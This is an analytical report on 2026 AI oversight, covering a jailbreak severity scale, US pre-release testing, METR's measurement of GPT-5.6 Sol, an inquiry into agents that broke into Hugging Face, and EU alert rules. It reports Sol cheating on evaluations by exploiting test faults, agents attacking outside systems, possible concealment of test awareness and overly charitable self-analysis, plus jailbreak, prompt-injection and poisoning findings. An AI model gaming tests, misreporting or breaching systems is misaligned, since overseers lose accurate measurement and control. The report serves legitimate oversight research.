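Anthropic complained that developers had no agreed way to decide which flaws to fix first, and that governments had no agreed way to decide when to act. It began to draft a shared framework with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. In early July it published a first version, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which scores a flaw on four criteria.

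| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools do as well | Experts work significantly faster |
| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work to find | Already public |

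The sum of the scores determines a level from 0 to 4, with each level meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors may raise the level if they think the formula underestimates the danger, but they can't lower it. A flaw that scores zero for capability gain is level 0, whatever its other scores.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a vulnerability from December 2021. If someone had bypassed a model's safeguards that month and used the model to find Log4Shell before any other tool could, the flaw in the safeguards would have been serious. Every security scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the same behaviour by the same model would score zero today.

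Amazon's finding would also be at level 0 if Anthropic's account of the evidence is correct. That is convenient for Anthropic, because the scoring system's rule about capability gain incorporates the company's main objection to the order. Comparing a flaw with existing tools is still the right place to start.

The scale has a weakness, however, because every new release raises the standard of comparison. A flaw in Fable 5 may score zero because GPT-5.5 can do the same things, and a flaw in OpenAI's next model may score zero because Fable 5 can, while the tools available to attackers keep improving. A government worried about the total danger would need a separate limit on what any public model may do.

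### What CAISI tested before Fable 5 returned

Before the government lifted the order, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that watches conversations and blocks suspicious requests. The company says the classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, a figure that doesn't cover other techniques. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests than the old one did. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users complained about refusals of basic biology questions and tighter limits on coding.

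According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic's statement is apparently the only public account of CAISI's findings. Neither CAISI nor the Commerce Department seems to have published how long the tests took, what the testers tried or how often they succeeded. The White House told CAISI to stop publishing assessments that month, so its silence isn't a sign that it disagreed. Lutnick confirmed only that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, in a post quoted in the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*.

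If CAISI really considered the old safeguards extraordinarily strong, it is unclear why its own department needed to order the model's suspension. CAISI may have had reservations that Anthropic left out. Anthropic has acknowledged that CAISI found weaknesses in the company's classifiers before, when CAISI and AISI tested early versions on models such as Opus 4. In any case, the strength of safeguards is little guide to how much an attacker gains when they fail, so CAISI's reported conclusion doesn't settle how serious Amazon's finding was.

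### OpenAI holds back GPT-5.6

On 26 June, the day the government partly restored Mythos 5, OpenAI announced that only a small group of trusted partners would get its new GPT-5.6 models at first. The government had asked the company to delay the general release, reportedly because of similar worries about hacking. RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm, reported that the government had vetted the partners. The restriction applied to the whole series, although OpenAI regarded only the flagship, Sol, as more capable than its earlier models. The general release followed in July.

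Delaying a model's release does less damage than withdrawing it later, because nobody depends on it yet. But the government hadn't published a standard for deciding which models to delay. OpenAI complied but objected that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default".

Both companies asked for a predictable process. OpenAI said it was working with the government on a "repeatable" one. Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, provide staff and computing power for the tests, and notify officials quickly of serious flaws. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic reportedly records a commitment to collaborate on future releases, so some of these promises may have been a condition of getting Fable 5 back.

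### Rules on pre-release testing by December 2026

The US had pre-release testing before the Fable order. By May 2026 all five major American developers had agreed to it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, and CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations. On 2 June, a week before Anthropic released Fable 5, President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, which set up a more formal system.

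The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes the intended process. National security agencies develop a classified benchmark for cyber skills, and a model that reaches a secret threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". Participating developers then give the government up to 30 days' access before releasing the model even to trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert would catch a mistake.

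The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) pointed out that the order expressly creates no licensing requirement. Just Security, a legal affairs site, argued that the government couldn't lawfully impose one without a statute, and that the order invokes none. But the Commerce Department used export controls against Fable 5 ten days after Trump signed the order, and a developer that declines to join the voluntary system now has to consider that the department might use them again. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the system "voluntary" in name only, which seems about right for the American companies with the most to lose.

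The detailed framework that the White House finished on 3 August constrains Chinese developers much less than American ones. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that nothing in it restricts open models after their release. A Chinese company that publishes its model's weights can therefore ignore the American tests.

Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House had disclosed neither the framework nor the testing metrics. The framework was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, AISI could lose much of its early access to American models. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that mainly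 large companies had seen the rules and that open-source developers had largely been left out.

The government can reasonably keep the benchmark secret without hiding the whole procedure. Tech Policy Press suggested keeping the tests classified and publishing a simple threshold, based on computing power or capability, so that developers know whether to expect a review. The Federation of American Scientists wants federally funded research centres to check the government's assessments.

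Separately, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in late September. In the accord, which is also voluntary, they promised stronger internal oversight. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the companies had agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but it quotes the White House's statement directly.

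Congress had passed nothing on the subject by late November. *United States*, written by the lawyer Tam at that time, describes several bipartisan bills that would require independent audits or pre-release evaluations. California already makes large developers publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and New York's law takes effect in January 2027. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), House members of both parties have formed a caucus that plans to assess the causes of AI failures quickly and advise Congress on how to respond.

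Anthropic has also drafted a bill that would make another Fable order much harder to issue. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that only the Commerce Department could seek to stop a model, and that it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that there was a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. Amazon's demonstration, as Anthropic describes it, would fall far short of that threshold. To make a case against Fable 5 under the bill, the department would have needed to show what the flaw let attackers do that they couldn't already do.

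## METR's attempt to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026

On 26 June 2026, the day OpenAI announced that only trusted partners would get GPT-5.6 at first, METR published a summary of its tests of the flagship model, Sol. METR mainly wanted to know whether Sol could do AI research without human help, which might make AI progress much faster. It calculated three time horizons, ranging from 11 hours to more than 270 hours, and told readers not to rely on any of them.

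The problem wasn't a lack of access. According to METR (2026), OpenAI gave it the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version (apparently one without the usual safeguards), the model's unedited reasoning, a guide to setting up OpenAI's harness, and answers to a questionnaire about risks.

### How a time horizon is calculated

A time horizon measures a model's ability in human working time. METR's suite has 228 tasks that software can score automatically, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, skilled professionals do most of the tasks as quickly as they can, and METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person takes 2 hours and another takes 8, the task counts as √(2 × 8) = 4 hours long. METR uses estimates for tasks without reliable human times.

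The model attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, and σ is the logistic function, which CAISI also used to compare DeepSeek V4 Pro with other models. METR's software finds the values of h and β that best fit the model's successes and failures. When t equals h, the formula gives a 50% chance of success, so h is the 50% time horizon. β determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

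The formula is simpler in terms of odds:

odds of success = (h ÷ t)^β

Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks (odds of 4 to 1) and 20% of 16-hour tasks (odds of 1 to 4). The curve that fits both results has β = 1 and h = 4 hours. The 80% time horizon on the same curve is one hour.

To get the 95% interval, the software draws random samples from the existing tasks and attempts, leaving some out and using others more than once, and recalculates the horizon for each sample. The interval therefore reflects how much the result depends on which tasks METR happened to include.

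A four-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people four hours, not to how long the model can work alone. Models usually finish much faster than people do. The model's chance of success also varies among tasks of that length, rather than being even on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people who are new to the project, and an experienced employee might need much less time.

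An evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks. The runs could finish in about a day, but they often break down, and staff have to check suspicious successes by hand.

### Problems with the method before June

In January 2026 one of the method's main authors wrote in a post for METR (2026) that many people overstated how precise time horizons are. Later that month METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228. METR (2026) reported that this raised its estimate of GPT-5's horizon from 138 minutes to 214. The new estimate was still within the old 95% interval of 68 to 281 minutes.

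In March METR corrected a mistake in its software. METR (2026) explains that the software had penalised large values of β, which made every curve a little too flat. To see why this matters, rearrange the formula:

h = t × odds^(1 ÷ β)

If a model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks, a β of 1 gives a horizon of 4 hours, but a β of 0.6 gives about 10 hours, because the flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. A strong model succeeds on most of the tasks METR has, so there are few failures on long tasks from which to estimate where the curve falls to 50%.

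The correction cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Aigazine had reported a horizon of about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 6 to nearly 98 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a corrected figure of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. The mistake was small compared with the uncertainty METR had already disclosed.

METR also tried other ways of calculating Opus 4.6's horizon, and most of them lowered it.

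| Calculation | Opus 4.6's 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's corrected method | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Treating all attempts at tasks under 15 minutes as successes | about 9 hours |
| Adjusting for errors in task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Using only tasks that METR keeps private | 7 hours 11 minutes |

Oddly, giving the model more successes lowers its horizon. Opus 4.6 sometimes failed very easy tasks, and the software flattened the whole curve to account for those failures. Without them, the curve is steeper and falls to 50% at a shorter task length.

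The figure for private tasks is lower mostly because Opus 4.6 did unusually well on a handful of public research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained the model on them. The adjustment for task lengths is very uncertain, but the estimated lengths can indeed be far off. METR found that about 80% of its staff's estimates were within a factor of four of the true length, so a task listed as 20 hours might take 5. Estimates for the longest tasks are especially likely to be too high.

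A tenfold increase in time horizon doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the 228 tasks using results from 26 models, and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were nearly as easy for the models as tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

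By May, METR's task suite was too easy to measure the best models reliably. METR gave Claude Mythos Preview a time horizon of "at least 16 hours" and added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. None of the suite's 228 tasks was longer than 30 hours. Only 31 were at least 8 hours long, and METR had measured how long humans took on just 5 of those. METR labelled the version it tested "early", so the figure may not describe the stronger version that Anthropic's partners apparently had.

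The 16-hour figure is still useful as a minimum. An official could tell from it that Mythos did better than Opus 4.6 on these tasks, but not by how much.

### Three results for Sol

METR started testing Sol with the same suite and found that the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested with its standard harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test or using forbidden methods instead of solving the task. It normally counts such attempts as failures, but for Sol it also published results under two other scoring rules.

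| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Attempt is dropped | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate, 270 hours, is about 24 times the lowest, 11.3 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that the highest is nearly seven weeks of full-time human work, while the lowest is roughly level with Opus 4.6's estimate and below Mythos's.

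A small invented example shows how a few attempts can make such a difference. Suppose a model tries ten 16-hour tasks once each. It solves four honestly, fails two and cheats on four. Assume that β is 0.6, which is about what Opus 4.6's 50% and 80% horizons (12 hours and 70 minutes) imply. The three rules then give:

- cheating counts as failure (4 successes, 6 failures): 16 × (4 ÷ 6)^(1 ÷ 0.6) ≈ 8 hours
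- cheating attempts dropped (4 successes, 2 failures): 16 × (4 ÷ 2)^(1 ÷ 0.6) ≈ 51 hours
- cheating counts as success (8 successes, 2 failures): 16 × (8 ÷ 2)^(1 ÷ 0.6) ≈ 161 hours

The success rate only doubles between the first rule and the last, but the horizon becomes twenty times as long because the curve of success rate against task length is so flat.

Dropping the attempts neither rewards nor punishes cheating, but it left METR with no data for several long tasks, which were the ones it most needed. If a strong model solves nearly every 10-minute task, the short tasks show only that its horizon is well above 10 minutes. Long tasks, on which it sometimes fails, show where its success rate falls to 50%. Without enough of them, the data hardly limit how high the horizon could be, and the top of the interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

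Dropping the attempts with cheating probably also makes the model look better than it is. A model is more likely to cheat on tasks it can't solve, so the remaining tasks are easier for it. Counting cheating as failure can make the model look worse than it is, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly without the loophole. Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. The 11.3-hour and 71-hour figures depend on METR having found the cheating, since any cheating it missed counts as success under every rule.

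The 11.3-hour figure is the easiest to compare with other models' horizons because METR applies the same rule to all of them. But the more often a model cheats, the more the rule lowers its figure, and METR thinks the wording of its instructions can affect how often a model cheats. A different prompt might have produced quite a different figure. METR concluded that none of the three figures was a robust measurement of what Sol can do.

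METR was already preparing harder tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November update added some tasks that were much longer than those in the original suite and others that were more open-ended. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) still warn in the full title of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

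### Whether METR's conclusion holds without the measurement

METR nevertheless concluded that Sol would not make fully automated AI research possible. It also judged that Sol's capabilities in AI self-improvement fell short of "Critical", the highest risk level in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Both suggested that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models at software and research tasks.

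OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) goes further and says none of the GPT-5.6 models reached even the lower "High" level for self-improvement. METR's conclusion also relied on OpenAI's scores, so the system card doesn't independently support it.

The argument is that Sol was not much better than other leading models, and those models could not do AI research on their own, so Sol couldn't either. The claim about other models was fairly safe in June 2026, but the claim about Sol is harder to check because METR's summary doesn't list the benchmark scores. A long-term trend showing that large jumps are unusual doesn't help much either, because METR tests new models partly to find out whether a large jump has happened.

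Still, the conclusion would be wrong only if Sol had made an enormous jump. Even a true horizon of 270 hours would not prove that a model can automate research. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, whereas researchers must decide which problems are worth working on and whether a surprising result is real. METR has found that models do worse on messier tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's and Google's data on their own use of AI to argue that models handle much shorter tasks in real research than METR's horizons suggest.

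Later evidence also supports the conclusion. In tests for the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. METR also spent 11 weeks that autumn studying AI research at Anthropic, where staff had unreleased models that finished training between July and October. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that humans still led the work and mostly used the models as research assistants. If those newer models hadn't replaced researchers by October, Sol probably couldn't have done so in June.

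METR's conclusion therefore looks right, but it covers only full automation. A model can speed up research a lot without being able to do it alone. The Anthropic study estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed around 80% of the acceleration to AI use, though it considered that share very uncertain. According to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's own team hadn't expected substantial acceleration at Anthropic. The June summary gave no estimate of such a speed-up at OpenAI. An official who took its conclusion to mean that AI was making little difference to AI research would have been badly misled.

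### OpenAI's right to approve the text

METR tested Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the summary before publication. METR disclosed this at the top of the page. It says the two sides had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information and trade secrets. It also says the review did not lead it to change its conclusions or tone.

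METR could publish anything that relied only on public information, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on private information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight" or as accountability that the public could depend on.

The warning applies to the main conclusion, which rested partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared with METR. If those scores had pointed to danger, OpenAI could have kept METR from publishing that finding. There is no sign that OpenAI suppressed anything, but its ability to do so makes METR's reassuring report weaker evidence.

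Companies have good reasons to want some control over what testers reveal. They are more willing to share technical details if they know a tester won't disclose them to competitors. METR thinks a review for that purpose is reasonable, and it supports trying such arrangements before anyone sets up formal oversight. A better contract would still state that the review covers only trade secrets, so that readers wouldn't have to rely on an informal understanding.

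### Six days at OpenAI in August

Sol's misbehaviour was easy to see, which METR found somewhat reassuring. OpenAI had noticed incidents during internal use and told METR about them, and METR took this as a sign that the company would also catch more serious misbehaviour. Transformer was less reassured, because another safety group, Apollo Research, had found that Sol mentioned being tested much less often than the previous model did. This might mean that Sol was worse at recognising tests, or that it recognised them without mentioning it.

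A much more serious incident followed in July, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Some of the agents ran on Sol, but most ran on an unreleased research model. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI took about a week to realise its agents were responsible. These were test runs, not the ordinary internal use that METR had mentioned in June, but the delay shows that METR had put too much faith in OpenAI's monitoring.

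OpenAI then let three outside researchers investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They published their findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail. They took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models, which they valued at about $400,000.

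The original plan was for two days at OpenAI's offices. The researchers started with about 285 records of individual agents' work, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the attack. They raised questions about how OpenAI had put the data together, and the company invited them back twice, for a total of six days. By the end they had about 1,300 records and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

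Three people couldn't read all that in six days, so they relied heavily on AI to analyse it, mainly Sol, the model that had run some of the agents in the attack. Sol made mistakes that the team didn't catch for some time, including missing a large amount of data for an early chart. It also tended to describe the agents' behaviour too charitably. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't rule out deliberate deception by Sol and that their report probably contains errors they haven't found. They also say they couldn't have done the work in the time available without AI.

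The investigation was still useful. Early reports had suggested that the agents were trying to steal the answers to a test, but the team concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. Outsiders would have had little chance of discovering this without the agents' written reasoning.

### What the investigators couldn't examine

OpenAI and the researchers agreed on seven questions, including one that OpenAI had asked to add. The questions covered events between 26 June and 13 July, and nearly all the evidence dated from 7 July or later. The researchers were not to judge OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its plans to prevent another incident. They also couldn't investigate whether the attack was part of a wider pattern or how training had produced the behaviour.

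In late July METR had proposed much fuller access for investigations of this kind. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the proposals, which readers can compare with the access the August team got.

| METR's proposal | August investigation |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved | Could run Sol, but not the model behind about 95% of the agents |
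| See complete records of the incident | Had most of the relevant records, many with small gaps |
| Interview staff | Spoke with nine researchers |
| Search the training data for similar behaviour | Outside the agreed scope |
| Take weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

METR also wants companies to log all such incidents and let independent researchers lead, or at least review, investigations of the worst ones. For deeper studies, it suggests removing parts of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes. It accepts that a narrower investigation can come first to establish the basic facts quickly. The August report fits that description fairly well, so comparing it with the full proposal is a little harsh. However, a narrow report is inadequate if a full one doesn't follow.

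Some online commenters on the report thought the team was far too small and the scope far too narrow. Others objected to calling the work independent when OpenAI could redact the text and refuse access next time. Some pointed out in OpenAI's defence that it had let the researchers return when the data proved inadequate.

OpenAI could redact any information that wasn't already public. The researchers' private report included more than 100 extracts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 to appear word for word in the public one. A statement on the first page says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, apart from the redactions the report notes.

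That statement resolves much of the concern about redaction, but not the concern about future access. Wijk and colleagues admit that they didn't want to discourage companies from inviting investigators, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. The narrow scope seems a more serious limitation. Someone deciding whether OpenAI can safely train its next model would need to know how the behaviour arose and whether the planned fixes would work, and the team wasn't allowed to investigate either.

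METR had much more time for its autumn study of Anthropic and saw far more than it could have in a quick test. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR worked there from 12 August to 29 October, with access to information about training and computing power, results from unreleased models, and interviews with staff. But Anthropic had the right to redact private information, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. Anthropic said the details could help other developers speed up their work. As a result of the redactions, readers had to trust METR's account of much of what it saw.

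## Fast evidence reviews and formal alerts for governments

The teams that tested Mythos, V4 Pro and Sol produced new measurements. Reviews of existing evidence can also help officials quickly. Recent examples include the Key Updates to the *International AI Safety Report* and a think tank's analysis of automated AI research. The European Union has also given a panel of scientists the right to send its regulator a formal alert about a model.

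### Why a yearly report was too slow

The first *International AI Safety Report* appeared in January 2025, the month DeepSeek released R1. Reasoning models were new, and it was unclear how much they would matter. By October, all the major developers were using reinforcement learning to improve their models' reasoning. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that they were publishing a First Key Update that month because one report a year couldn't keep up with advances in AI. Yoshua Bengio chairs the report, and Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl are its lead writers.

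Their figures support the decision. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over 100 fields, had risen from about 5% at the start of the year to about 25%. The best models' 50% time horizon on software and research tasks had grown from about 40 minutes in January to over two hours in August. An official who relied on the January report would have planned for models with about a third of the August horizon.

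Most of the improvement had come without larger training runs. A regulation that covers only models trained with a lot of computing power could therefore miss a model that improved in some other way.

The first update also covered risks. The best models' success rate at writing working exploits for real software flaws in one attempt rose from below 10% to almost 30% in 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all released models with extra safeguards because of the models' knowledge of biology and other dangerous fields. Bengio and colleagues also reported limits. Models still succeeded less than 40% of the time on realistic workplace tests such as simulated customer service, and the overall effects on the job market were small.

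A month later, *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) covered safeguards and risk management. It reported that at least 12 companies had published safety frameworks, more than twice as many as a year before. It also reported that as few as 250 malicious documents in a model's training data could make the model misbehave in response to particular prompts.

Their most useful number for an official is probably the one on prompt injection, in which an attacker gives a model text designed to get around its safeguards. Sophisticated attackers succeeded about half the time when they had ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, that would mean a success rate of only about 7% per attempt:

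1 − 0.5^(1 ÷ 10) ≈ 0.07

A company could truthfully advertise that its model resists 93% of attacks even though an attacker who tries several times would have an even chance of succeeding.

### How the updates are made

Two lead writers and 11 others wrote the second update, with 23 senior advisers. A panel representing 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD gave "technical feedback only" and endorsed no policy. Bengio has final responsibility for the text, so governments don't have to agree on the wording. AISI and Mila, a Montreal research institute linked to Bengio, provide the administrative staff.

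Both updates came out about two months after their newest evidence, which gives an idea of how long an update takes. The first, from October, used time-horizon data up to August. The second, from November, includes results for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model released in September. The 2026 edition took a year from the start of planning, though it could presumably include late results too.

Two months is quick for a document with this many contributors but far too slow for a government deciding how to react to a release. The updates better suit officials drafting a law or planning next year's budget.

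The second update covers less than the full report and had less checking. It leaves out society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, which was postponed to the 2026 edition. Its list of contributors has no separate group of reviewers from industry and civil society, which the full report had. It also contains at least one small mistake. According to its caption, the chart of prompt-injection results covers models released up to July 2025, but it includes GPT-5, from August, and Sonnet 4.5. This doesn't affect the conclusion. A bigger concern is that developers reported these success rates themselves.

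The updates' precise numbers went out of date fastest. Three months after the first update, METR used a larger task suite and raised its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon by more than half. The second update's vaguer statement that open-weight models trailed closed ones by less than a year has held up well, since the main estimates in 2026 ranged from about three to eight months.

### Checking the claims in "Pacing the Frontier"

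In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The Institute for Progress identified three claims behind the request: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would be dangerous, and that having the option to slow it down is a good response. The letter did not specifically justify any of them.

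The think tank probably published its analysis at least about two months after the letter, since the analysis mentions a US–Chinese dialogue on AI in September 2026.

Two companion essays on Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith's blog, brought the analysis to a wider audience. Smith credits the first to Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress. Fist and Khan wrote the second, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, with Tao Burga, Arthur Tellis, Ben Schifman, Jonah Weinbaum and Olivia Scharfman. The essays summarise the full analysis, so they shouldn't count as separate support for it.

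#### Progress towards automation

The Institute for Progress thinks there is good evidence of rapid progress towards automation. It divides AI research into software engineering and "research taste", or judgement about which experiments are worth trying.

The evidence on engineering is stronger. The analysis cites METR's finding that time horizons double roughly every seven months, and notes that Anthropic's models now beat humans with the same time limit at speeding up model training. The seven-month figure may well understate recent progress. In the January 2026 post that the analysis cites, METR put the doubling time at about 196 days since 2019 but only 89 days since 2024. Over a year, a horizon would become about 3.3 times as long at the seven-month rate and about 17 times as long at the 89-day rate. METR's software correction in March lowered the latest estimates, so the recent doubling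 time is probably somewhat longer than 89 days.

For research taste, the analysis relies heavily on Anthropic's studies of its own models. In one study, models working on an open AI safety problem achieved a 97% improvement, compared with 23% for two human researchers who had a similar amount of time. This is limited evidence because the comparison covers only two people and one problem.

The letter also made a stronger claim than the think tank supports. The employees wrote that companies are *close* to full automation, but a trend shows only that they are getting closer. The think tank acknowledges that its data don't show when full automation will happen. It cites OpenAI's target of a "true automated researcher" by March 2028 and a simple METR forecast that AI will do over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032.

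#### Faster progress and greater danger

The think tank is much less sure that automation will make AI improve faster. Anthropic's benchmarking suggested that its Mythos models had started a steeper trend, but Epoch AI's independent index showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026.

Even full automation might only keep progress at its current rate. If researchers already wait for chips to run their experiments, ten times as many researchers won't run ten times as many experiments. Good ideas may also become harder to find. METR's autumn study of Anthropic has since provided some evidence of acceleration, though only at one company.

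The Institute for Progress calls the dangers plausible but hard to evaluate with existing evidence. It mainly argues that if models improved much faster, defenders would have less time to prepare for each new ability. This matters more in some fields than in others. A company can let defenders use a new model to find and fix software flaws before attackers get access to it, but preparing for an engineered virus is much harder.

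The analysis also warns that companies could lose control of their models, citing the attack on Hugging Face. There is direct evidence of this problem, but not that automated research would make it worse. The analysis also warns that one company could gain too much power by keeping its best models to itself, a concern the think tank describes as speculative.

### Turning uncertainty into thresholds

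The Institute for Progress wants the government and companies to decide in advance which kinds of automated research would be too dangerous, and how to respond if a company starts doing them. The company would then have incentives to move some researchers and chips to other work, such as making models safer, strengthening society's defences or getting existing AI into wider use. The institute doesn't recommend slowing AI research now.

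This "if-then" approach could appeal to people who disagree about the future, because they only have to agree on which developments would justify action, not on a forecast. Someone who expects AI to reach the threshold in 2028 gets a plan, and someone who believes it never will gives up nothing by agreeing to it.

CAISI would write the guidelines after consulting companies and outside testers. The guidelines would cover the thresholds, how closely people must supervise automated research, and how to divide resources between making models more capable and making them safe. However, crossing a threshold would only "trigger consideration" of moving resources, not require it.

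The analysis also leaves the "if" incomplete, because it proposes no threshold. Choosing one would be difficult, as METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol show. If officials had decided to act when a model's 50% time horizon passed 40 hours, the same test runs could have put Sol above or below the threshold, because its horizon was 11.3 or 71 hours depending on how METR scored cheating. Officials would have to agree on the scoring rules as well as the number, preferably before anyone knew which model the rules would affect.

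They would also need someone to take measurements inside the companies, where the most advanced models are. The think tank wants CAISI to station staff there and to have a budget of at least $84 million a year. It had previously recommended that CAISI have 184 staff, about six times as many as it appears to have.

The 23 recommendations are meant to be worthwhile even if automated research turns out to be harmless. Some clearly are, such as protecting people who report dangerous practices. But seven aim to extend the American lead over China, through measures such as tighter chip controls, better protection of model weights and more electricity for data centres. Export controls can cost chip companies sales. Readers can also support many of these policies without accepting the argument about automated research, so support for the policies wouldn't show agreement on a threshold.

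The case for extending the lead uses a rapid assessment like those CAISI produces. The analysis puts the American lead at about eight months, which matches CAISI's estimate for V4 Pro but is longer than the lead implied by CAISI's later results for GLM-5.2.

### Article 90 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models, can't simply ignore an alert under Article 90 of the AI Act the way officials can ignore a Key Update or a think tank.

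The alert comes from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. According to Digital Policy Alert, the Commission stopped taking applications in September 2025 but did not establish the panel until 1 June 2026. The AI Office's enforcement powers started two months later, on 2 August.

#### Grounds and contents

Under the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 90 Alerts of Systemic Risks by the Scientific Panel*, the panel can issue an alert if it has reason to suspect that a model either poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions in Article 51, which defines the models with "systemic risk" that carry extra legal duties. "Reason to suspect" is a fairly low standard, so the panel doesn't need to have tested the model.

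The second ground could help with models trained with little computing power. As adopted in 2024, Article 51 presumes that a model belongs in the higher category if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. DeepSeek-V3, for example, took less than a third of that. The panel could still argue that such a model belongs in the higher category because of its abilities or impact.

An alert must name a contact at the company, describe the facts and give the panel's reasons, according to activeMind.legal's copy of the article. The panel adds any other information it considers relevant, including information it has gathered itself.

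#### What happens to an alert

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (European Commission, 2025) sets out the procedure for alerts. Panel members can prepare an alert on their own initiative, but a majority of the whole panel (31 of 60 members) must approve it. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers or close the alert.

The two weeks start only when the alert is complete. Suppose the panel sends an alert on 1 March. On 10 March the AI Office asks for more information, which arrives on 31 March. The decision is then due on 14 April, six weeks after the panel sent the alert. The regulation sets no time limit for drafting the alert or voting on it.

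An alert can lead to three kinds of action. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents and information from the company. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model or appoint experts, possibly from the panel, to do so. Under Article 93, it can ask the company to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. The AI Office has to make a decision about the alert, but it doesn't have to take any of these steps.

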